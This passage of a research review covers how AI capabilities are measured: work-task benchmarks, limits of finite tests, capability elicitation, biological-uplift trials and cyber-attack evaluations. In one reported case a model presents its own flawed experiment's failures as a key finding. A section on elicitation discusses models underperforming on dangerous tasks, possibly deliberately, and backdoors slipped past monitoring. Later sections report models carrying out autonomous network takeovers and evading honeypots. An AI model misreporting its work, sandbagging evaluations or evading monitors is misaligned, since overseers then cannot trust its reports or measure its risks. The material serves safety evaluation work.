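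A score of 65% may come from meeting the easier requirements, so it does not mean that the models were two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement, which are also harder to put into a benchmark.

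Epoch repeated the test with six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. An employer therefore can't assume that a model with a leading index score can do this work unaided.

But these tasks come from one small research organisation. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so a company that mainly wants software written could choose badly by picking the overall winner. The tasks in a test need to resemble the work the buyer wants done, as well as being realistic.

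When each worker produces more, the organisation may not deliver much more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. One possible reason is that people still have to review the code, test it and decide what to build, and these steps did not speed up as much. A test of coding alone would not reveal such a limit.

### A review of 28 deployments

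In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) review 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which a system did well on some measure but fell short in use. They find three recurring problems. Sometimes the measure was a poor substitute for the goal. For example, a healthcare algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. In other cases, a short-term gain did not last, or nobody checked whether it did. And sometimes a good average hid poor results for one group or at one site.

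Their proposed remedy is to measure the change in what people can do:

U = C(after) − C(before)

C is a list of measures of a person's capability, such as speed, accuracy and how well they work without help. The measured effect of an AI assistant on C depends on the baseline. Suppose a programmer fixes ten bugs a week before getting an assistant. Six months later, the programmer fixes 14 a week with the assistant but only eight without it. The assistant's immediate help is 14 − 8 = 6 extra fixes a week, but the lasting change in the programmer's own skill is 8 − 10 = −2 fixes a week. A benchmark of the assistant alone would measure neither effect.

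The review can't show how common such gaps are. It includes only documented gaps, which excludes deployments that went as the benchmark suggested, and Mondal and Bhardwaj describe no method for finding or sampling cases. The paper's count of cases also varies between 24 and 28. Several of the systems are older than generative AI, including a score for predicting reoffending and an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In one case, they infer from memory experiments, not from a deployed system, that AI summaries probably weaken learning. The review is more useful as a list of things to check before a deployment than as evidence that benchmarks usually mislead.

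### What benchmarks are still good for

Mondal and Bhardwaj think benchmarks are valuable for tracking capabilities and for quick decisions when little is at stake. They object to treating a good score as sufficient evidence when a failure would have serious consequences.

Epoch's results also give benchmarks some support. The two models that led its work test in October were also at or near the top of its index, so the index helped identify strong candidates. The index's component scores can be more informative than the total. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Kan and colleagues later found that Astra's successor was weak at software engineering on their work-based test, as a reader of the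 separate scores might have guessed.

As models have improved on benchmarks, they have also improved somewhat at real work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Benchmarks are also much cheaper than Epoch's test, which needs people to grade each piece of work, so a developer can run them on every new version of a model. A buyer can therefore use benchmarks to choose a few candidates and then try those on its own tasks. But the benchmarks have to be sound, and Mantell and Stewart report that in its latest reviews, Epoch verified one benchmark, found flaws in three, and had too little information to judge four others.

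### When a finite test can support a general claim

A claim about capability covers more cases than any test can include. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove when a limited number of questions can support such a claim. They assume that the model stays fixed, that the tester sees only the scores of its answers, and that the tester knows the full range of tasks the claim covers. In practice, the last assumption is often false.

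Their positive result concerns averages. Suppose a tester wants to know a model's average error in each of m environments, such as different groups of customers. All the estimates should be within ε of the truth, with a chance of at most δ that any is not. If the environments have nothing in common, the tester has to test each one separately, and the number of questions grows in proportion to m. If they overlap, the tester can use one shared set of questions and reweight the scores for each environment. The number of questions then grows in proportion to

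(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²

V measures how well one shared test can cover all the environments. Let q be the distribution of questions in the shared test and p the distribution in one environment. For each environment, the tester averages (p/q − 1)² over the questions in the shared test, then takes the largest of these averages. V is the smallest value of that maximum over all choices of q.

If 100 groups of customers each ask only kinds of questions that no other group asks, V is 99, so 1 + V is 100 and sharing saves nothing. If each group's questions instead come evenly from half of a common pool, a test that covers the whole pool evenly gives every question a weight of either 2 or 0. V is then at most 1, so 1 + V is at most 2. Wu and colleagues also prove that many testing methods can't avoid the dependence on V, as long as no environment puts far more weight than the test does on very rare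 questions.

Their negative result concerns claims that a model is right in every case, or in all but a few. If each question consists of n bits (zeros and ones), there are 2ⁿ possible questions. No test of T questions can reliably count the model's failures to within M if

T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²

The proof compares a model that never fails with one that fails only on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive questions at a random position. Under this condition, the test misses the block at least three times in four, and when it does, the two models give identical answers on the test. Limiting the model's size doesn't help, because even a very small program can have such a flaw.

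Adding two numbers below about a million, for example, gives roughly 1.1 trillion possible questions (n = 40). Even ten million test questions could not reliably distinguish a perfect model from one that fails on 27,000 of the possible questions. The flawed model is wrong on one question in 40 million. That would hardly matter for most products, but it would matter if a single failure could cause a disaster or if an attacker could find the block of questions the model fails on.

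The negative result assumes nothing about how the answers to different questions are related. If the tester can assume a relation, a few tests can be enough. Suppose a model reports whether the number of ones in certain positions of its input is odd or even, and the tester is unsure only which positions it uses. If it uses the wrong ones, it is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so a test of 20 random questions would miss the error only about once in a million times. A tester who claims that a language model has learned to add is assuming some relation of this kind between the questions in the test and the rest. A structural split can test part of that assumption, for instance by checking whether accuracy stays the same for longer numbers, but it can't rule out an isolated block of failures. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks, though their proof is for logic circuits.

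### Capability evaluations as upper bounds

A developer deciding whether to release a possibly dangerous model doesn't need to predict exactly what it will do. It may be enough to show that the harm will stay below some limit. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* therefore defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. It has four steps:

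1. **Choose a measure of risk.** One example is the number of backdoors (hidden security holes) that a coding model puts into a company's software each month.
2. **Build a proxy task.** It should resemble the dangerous task or contain easier parts of it.
3. **Elicit the capability.** Testers try to get performance on the proxy task at least as good as any that could occur in deployment.
4. **Extrapolate.** The developer uses the result to estimate a limit on the real risk.

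Suppose testers make 500 attempts to get a backdoor past a company's monitoring system, and the system catches all of them. The testers can then be 95% confident that the success rate of such attempts is below about 0.6%. If the model could make at most 1,000 attempts a month in deployment, the developer can expect no more than about six a month to succeed. But the calculation holds only if the testers' attempts are at least as good as the model's own would be.

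The choice of which risk to measure can already leave a gap, because a bound on backdoors, for example, gives no assurance about a danger that nobody thought to measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

When the danger comes from users, a team of testers stands in for them, and the bound holds only if the team is at least as capable as they are. Redwood Research suggests that 100 full-time contractors would probably have more labour and skill than the lone attackers they represent. No team can stand in for everyone who might work on a model with public weights, because people may find better ways to use or fine-tune it for years after its release. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation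 whenever methods improve and respond to the result.

When the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, the bound fails if the model does better in deployment than in the test. A model may do badly on a dangerous task because developers trained it to avoid harm, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version trained to comply with every request. A model may also do badly because it imitates what a person would do when another method would suit it better. Redwood Research gives the example of research engineering agents, which check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. Training them to copy the experts might make them worse.

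Testers can also fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the test. This works only if the model underperforms on the training tasks as well and the training penalises it for doing so. Suppose the model underperforms on one of ten dangerous tasks, perhaps deliberately, and the testers randomly choose five tasks for training and keep the other five for testing. Half the time, the weak task ends up in the test, and nothing in the training corrects it. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations also won't bring out the model's full ability on a task it can do better than any demonstrator.

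Researchers can check an elicitation method by using it on a model with a known hidden ability. They train the model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, then test whether the method can recover the ability without the password. Success with several kinds of hidden ability would be good evidence for the method, but it might still fail to bring out abilities that nobody has observed, or weaknesses that arise naturally rather than by design. Developers can allow for some remaining error by leaving a margin between the measured capability and the level they consider dangerous.

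Sometimes a developer can't establish a low enough bound. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

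## Biological capability: test scores and laboratory results

The worry that a model could help novices develop biological weapons is a worry about uplift, the improvement in what people achieve with an AI model over what they achieve without it. No ethical experiment can measure that directly, so researchers use harmless substitutes. They have collected three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What counts as success | What it leaves out |
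|---|---|---|
| A model answers expert questions | The right answer | Whether a person could get that answer from the model and use it |
| People answer questions with a model's help | The right answer, or working code | Work with real cells, liquids and equipment |
| People work in a laboratory with a model's help | A physical result that passes a check | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together |

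For the models of mid-2025, the first two kinds of evidence were alarming and the third was much less so.

### Expert questions

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies every true one, so guessing rarely works. Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial described below, writes in an essay for METR that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions from their own specialties. But the experts averaged only about 22%, so a model could beat most of them and still often be wrong.

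Other tests require more than answering questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives models software tools and tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models match or exceed experts on it. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that existing benchmarks often use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. A model that does well on published figures can therefore still misread a beginner's photograph of a failed experiment.

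Righetti notes that companies used to cite such benchmarks as reassurance, because a model that knew less than experts was unlikely to replace their advice. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so companies can no longer use the scores that way. But a high score doesn't show that a novice could do anything dangerous with the model.

### Novices at a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use the knowledge in the models. Ten of the 57 participants had backgrounds such as English or political science. Over two months, they answered questions from six task sets, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one long task from the remaining two sets, with or without models. Participants had up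 to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Overall accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times. Participants with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. Some of the average scores were:

| Task set | Internet only | With models |
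|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One programming task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Four of the sets also had scores from experts, who could use the internet but not language models. Novices with models beat the experts on three, including the first two tests in the table. The experts did better on the fourth, a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

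Long-Form Virology is the only set on which models did not improve participants' results, but this is weak evidence that they can't help with such work. The researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, so no one had to search for it, and a model might have helped most with that search. They did not give the paper to the models. They also left out part of the instructions by accident, and the models refused some requests.

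On most question sets, a model working alone scored higher than a novice with access to several models. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so part of the gap probably came from people overruling correct answers. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. That result is less reliable because a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online.

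The scores on six of the eight sets come from ten people, so they reflect those people's abilities better than those of novices in general. Some participants also had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them, which most novices lack.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind. It had 153 participants, while earlier public studies of hands-on work had ten or fewer. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

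The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the scientists who checked the results didn't know which group each sample came from. Three core tasks stood in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Two further tasks tested measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. The success rates, most of them from a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, were:

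| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance. Its P value of 0.759 means that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

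The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. The group with models succeeded more often, though the difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success rates was larger (80% with models against 62.5% without) and significant (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one significant result could more easily have arisen by chance.

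Hong and colleagues also looked for smaller effects with Bayesian models, which combine data with starting assumptions to estimate how probable each size of effect is. One model pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. It estimated that access to language models would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, even though fewer people completed it with models than without. It is higher than the raw result because it draws on the other tasks, where the group with models mostly did better. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

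Another analysis divided four of the tasks into steps and compared how far people got. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. For each task, the probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. These step results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, and with so few, even a doubling of the odds of success would probably have gone unnoticed. Suppose models really do double the odds. If 6.6% of people finish without them, 12.3% finish with them. The chance that a trial of this size detects the difference is its statistical power, which a short calculation can approximate:

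1. The true difference is 12.3 − 6.6 = 5.7 percentage points.
2. With about 76 people in each group, chance alone gives the observed difference a standard error of about 4.7 points.
3. For a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.645 standard errors, or about 7.8 points.
4. The observed difference must therefore exceed the true one by about 2.1 points, which happens about a third of the time.

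Hong and colleagues' own figure for the study's power is 36%. They give 73% for a tripling of the odds, which would mean 17.4% of people finishing with models. They had planned for 90% power, but that assumed 18.8% would finish without models and 40.4% with them.

The trial is more informative about large effects. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet-only group to 6.9 points in favour of the group with models. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that models would raise the completion rate from 12% to 27%, a 15-point increase that is well outside that interval. As a ratio, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

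How much an effect inside that range would matter depends on how much uplift increases risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 trial is good evidence against a fivefold uplift from the models of that time, but it can't distinguish a twofold uplift from no effect.

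The main outcome was also demanding, because participants had to complete all three core tasks. Given the success rates on each task, about 1% of the internet-only group and 2% of the other group would have completed all three if success on each task were independent. The actual rates were several times higher, so the successes were concentrated in the same few people. One or two unusually able participants in either group could have reversed the result.

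### Why models helped less at the bench

A popular explanation for the weak result is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by watching and practising and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

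However, tacit knowledge doesn't explain the pattern of results very well. Growing cells depends on skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it, and models seemed to help most on this task. Assembling DNA includes a planning stage that people can do entirely on a computer, yet models did not raise the final success rate.

In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND published a new analysis of that planning stage. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several options, of which only some were right, and the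 notebooks recorded what they finally used:

| Participants with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of all 56 participants, 12 succeeded (21%), which makes the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. Among the 29 who planned correctly, and so could have succeeded, the rate was 41%. Correcting the other participants' plans might not have raised their success rate to 41%, because those who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But the models often gave wrong advice at a stage that required no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

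A second explanation is that participants didn't know how to get good help. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model to diagnose a problem. The on-screen study supports this, since models alone usually did better than novices who used them. The laboratory data support it less, because among people with models, neither heavier use nor more uploaded images predicted success in growing cells, although the estimates are imprecise. Novices may also have trouble recognising a wrong answer, however many questions they ask.

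Time pressure could explain why people with models got further without finishing more often. They had 156 hours in total, and the researchers didn't let them study the tasks outside the sessions. The RNA measurement task opened only in the 23rd session. With more time, people with models might have completed more tasks, or the internet-only group might have caught up.

These explanations can all be partly true. Comparing the two studies can't separate them, because the participants, tasks and definitions of success differed. A cleaner experiment would give the same people an on-screen and a bench version of each task, and give some of them correct written plans. The obstacle would be the hands-on work if people with correct plans still failed at the bench, and poor advice if they succeeded much more often than people without the plans.

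### Are novices the right people to test?

Some biosecurity researchers think trials should focus on people with training, who know which questions to ask and can catch a model's mistakes. These people may therefore benefit from a new model well before novices do, and a policy triggered only when novices succeed would then take effect too late. Past attackers also had expertise. For example, trained scientists led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway.

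The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass deaths, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, but its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include only 0.2 on average. Novices could then pose the greater total risk even if each one were much less likely to succeed than an expert. This assumes that the wish to do harm is equally common in both groups and that a novice's chance of success isn't close to zero.

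The categories "novice" and "expert" also leave out people in between. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university-level biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The laboratory trial found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of models on participants' performance at growing cells. But 84% of its participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so it had almost nobody with substantial training for comparison.

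Most published studies of people with more training have measured written work. In 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates planned the reconstruction of a virus, and those with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In 2026, Anthropic ran another planning trial with 33 such biologists. They averaged 64% with a model and 37% without, and graders found no plan fully workable.

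These results suggest that newer models give experts substantial help with planning, but no comparable trial has tested experts doing laboratory work. Righetti wants researchers to start designing such trials now, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success in novel research is harder to define. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do, so a small trial could easily end up with unequal groups. Having each expert do one task with a model and a similar task without it, in random order, could reduce this problem. Zhang and colleagues similarly alternated conditions for their ten non-technical participants.

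Trials with novices estimate how many more people could carry out a known procedure with a model's help, while trials with experts estimate how much more a skilled person could do. In its release decisions, Anthropic similarly asks whether a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon and, separately, whether it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

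### What the trial implies for later models

By September 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had crossed the first of these thresholds but not the second. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) gives this judgement "with some uncertainty", and its card for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same conclusion. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with extra biological safeguards. These judgements are consistent with the laboratory trial, which tested much older models and could have missed a moderate effect even in those.

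Two developments give reason to expect a larger effect from newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions much better. Laboratory robots could also reduce the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* describes an OpenAI model that wrote and ran the instructions for a robot, which then successfully assembled DNA. It is unknown how much these improvements would raise a novice's chance of completing the whole workflow, and no comparable bench trial of the newer models seems to have been published.

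Benchmark scores can't yet fill that gap. To predict laboratory results from benchmark scores, researchers need both measurements for models of different ability, just as they need many models to fit a line between ID and OOD accuracy. The 2025 trial supplies roughly one such pair of measurements, because its participants could switch freely between models. One pair can't determine the slope of a line, so a rise in benchmark scores since then could mean a large rise in uplift or hardly any.

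The trial doesn't set an upper bound on the danger from mid-2025 models either, because a determined person could take longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help and learn to use the models better. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and did each task separately, sometimes in a simplified form. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate or as evidence that novices could complete a whole project on their own.

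More trials would supply the missing data points, and Righetti proposes running one about every six months to check whether the faster benchmarks still predict uplift. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he estimates for LAB-Bench. But it took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while participants were in the laboratory. Even on that schedule, developers would release some models before the next trial was complete. If the trial then found substantial uplift, a developer could still tighten a model's safeguards, unless its weights were already public.

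## Cyber capability: exercises, realistic networks and real systems

Trials of biological uplift are slow because people have to carry out a model's advice by hand. In hacking, a model with access to a computer can carry out the attack itself, so testers can watch a complete attack on a simulated network within hours. The evidence ranges from short puzzles to incidents on systems that people depend on:

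| Kind of evidence | What the model has to do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | Exploit a weakness in a small practice system | Real software and the choice of a target |
| Reproduction of a known flaw | Make an attack work against real software | Discovering the flaw, which others have already described |
| Simulated network | Find targets and chain many steps together | Usually, defenders who respond to the attack |
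| Flaw with no public solution | Work out an attack that nobody has published | Usually, the rest of the attack |
| Incident on a live system | Get past whatever security is really there | The testers' control over the conditions |

### Puzzles and known flaws

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a model must exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden string of characters (the flag). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used such puzzles since 2023, and before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model succeeded on them 73% of the time in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a later comparison on expert tasks, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

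These narrow tasks soon became too easy to measure the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, although AISI limited both to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't estimate how long a task must be before they start to fail.

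Tests on known flaws use real software. The tester gives the model a vulnerable program and some information about the flaw, and the model has to trigger it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 81 papers, lists one such test from 2025 with 1,507 flaws in open-source software. The best agent scored 17.9% at one of the test's difficulty levels.

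Newer models do far better on a similar test. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 209 published flaws in how programs handle memory. GPT-5.5 triggered 201 (96%), Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 167 (80%) and GPT-5.3-Codex triggered 161 (77%). The agents received diagnostics from a crash caused by each flaw, so they did not have to discover the flaws themselves. They also did not have to use the flaws to break into anything.

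### From single steps to a whole attack

The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested two OpenAI models on short tasks, multi-stage attacks and real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
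| Short tasks: evading defences | 51% | 52% |
| Ten multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| 226 tasks on real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |

The newer model succeeded more than twice as often as the older one on multi-stage scenarios, although the two performed fairly similarly on the short tasks.

Part of the difference arises because errors compound, as they do in other long tasks. If a model succeeds at each of an attack's ten steps 90% of the time, with independent failures and no retries, its chance of completing the attack is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Other assumptions give very different results, even though the success rate on a first attempt at a step is 90% throughout:

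| Assumption | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each step, with independent failures | 35% |
| One retry at each step | 90% |
| Three attempts at the whole attack, each starting afresh | 72% |
| Unlimited retries, but half of first-attempt failures are permanent | 60% |
| Unlimited retries, but each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attack | 58% |
| Half the networks are easy (98% per step) and half are hard (82%) | 48% |
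| All ten steps succeed together or fail together | 90% |

One retry reduces the chance of failing a step from 10% to 1%, which raises the chance of completing ten steps to about 90% (0.99^10). But this assumes that the model notices its mistake and that the second attempt is independent of the first. If half of its failures come from something it doesn't know, it will fail 5% of steps however often it tries, and its chance of completing all ten is at most about 60% (0.95^10).

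Correlated errors can therefore lower or raise the chance of success. Correlation between attempts at the same step makes retries less useful, while correlation between different steps makes a complete attack more likely because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. A tester who knows only the 90% figure can't tell which applies.

Defenders matter to this calculation because a model that can retry unnoticed is in a much better position than one whose first mistake might alert them. In Irregular's tests, evasion was the only short-task skill that hardly improved.

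Models that had learned separate skills often failed at tasks that combined them, so the 90% may also not hold inside a longer attack. In a network, the model has to decide what to do next, a choice the tester has already made in a puzzle. However, an attacker needs only one route, and a real network may offer several.

### Simulated networks

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

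AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 3 out of 10 attempts would imply a 96.3% success rate per step, and finishing 6 would imply 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would then double the rate of complete attacks. But with only ten attempts, luck could account for much of the difference. The 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is about 7% to 65%.

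A failed chain also reveals little about the steps after the failure. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so the result was not evidence that it would fail with that equipment. The newer version completed the whole simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

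In both simulations, the attacker starts with access to the network. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also tests how well agents break in. One part has 15 real web applications with 110 flaws, and the other has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. At the hardest level, the agent receives only the address of a web application or of the network's entry point. Easier levels add information, such as which pages have flaws or how the network is connected.

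The best of six systems was GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's coding tool Codex:

| | Fewest hints | More concrete hints |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Internal networks | 31.7% | 46.3% |

Hints doubled GPT-5.5's success rate on web applications, so finding the target was a large part of the difficulty. Even with hints, though, it succeeded on only 33% of the tasks. In Heldt and colleagues' test of known vulnerabilities, where it had crash diagnostics, it triggered 96% of the flaws. The two tests also involve different kinds of flaws, so the gap between these rates doesn't measure the effect of information alone.

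Some of the networks in Liu and colleagues' test have defences, including honeypots, which are decoy machines that reveal an intruder. Agents often triggered the honeypots and left other warning signs, although they sometimes altered their attacks to get past a machine's defences. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds a second AI agent that defends the network during the attack.

AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no route that its builders deliberately left open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

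GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite succeeding at 94% of Irregular's short network attacks, another case of good scores on short tasks not carrying over. The newer models' success is strong evidence that they can break into a fairly secure network without human help. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the likely success rate on this network above about 74%. But all 12 runs used the same network, so, like a test on images from a single hospital, they don't show how often the models would succeed elsewhere.

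Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other reasons for caution. No security team was watching the simulated network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had turned off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public version. The missing security team and the head start could make the test easier than a real attack. Turning off the safeguards helps show what the model can do, but it makes the result less informative about what an ordinary user could do with it.

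### Flaws with no public solution

A model may reproduce a published flaw partly because its training data included the advisory, the attack or the repair. Heldt and colleagues therefore built five software environments around flaws with no public solution. Some were real flaws that the researchers had reported privately and that nobody had yet repaired, and one environment was a variant of a protocol that they constructed themselves. Seven systems, each a model with its tools, had up to three hours to attack or repair the software. Programs, not language models, awarded scores between 0 and 1, with partial credit. The averages were:

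| Environment | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. These results do not show that models help attackers more than defenders overall, because the two tasks have different scoring rules and the researchers chose software they knew well instead of a random sample.

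These scores are lower than the 77% to 96% on the 209 published flaws, but the models, tasks and scoring all differed. Heldt and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of publication from these other differences. A cleaner comparison would test the same models on flaws of similar kinds and difficulty, some published before the models' training ended and some never published.

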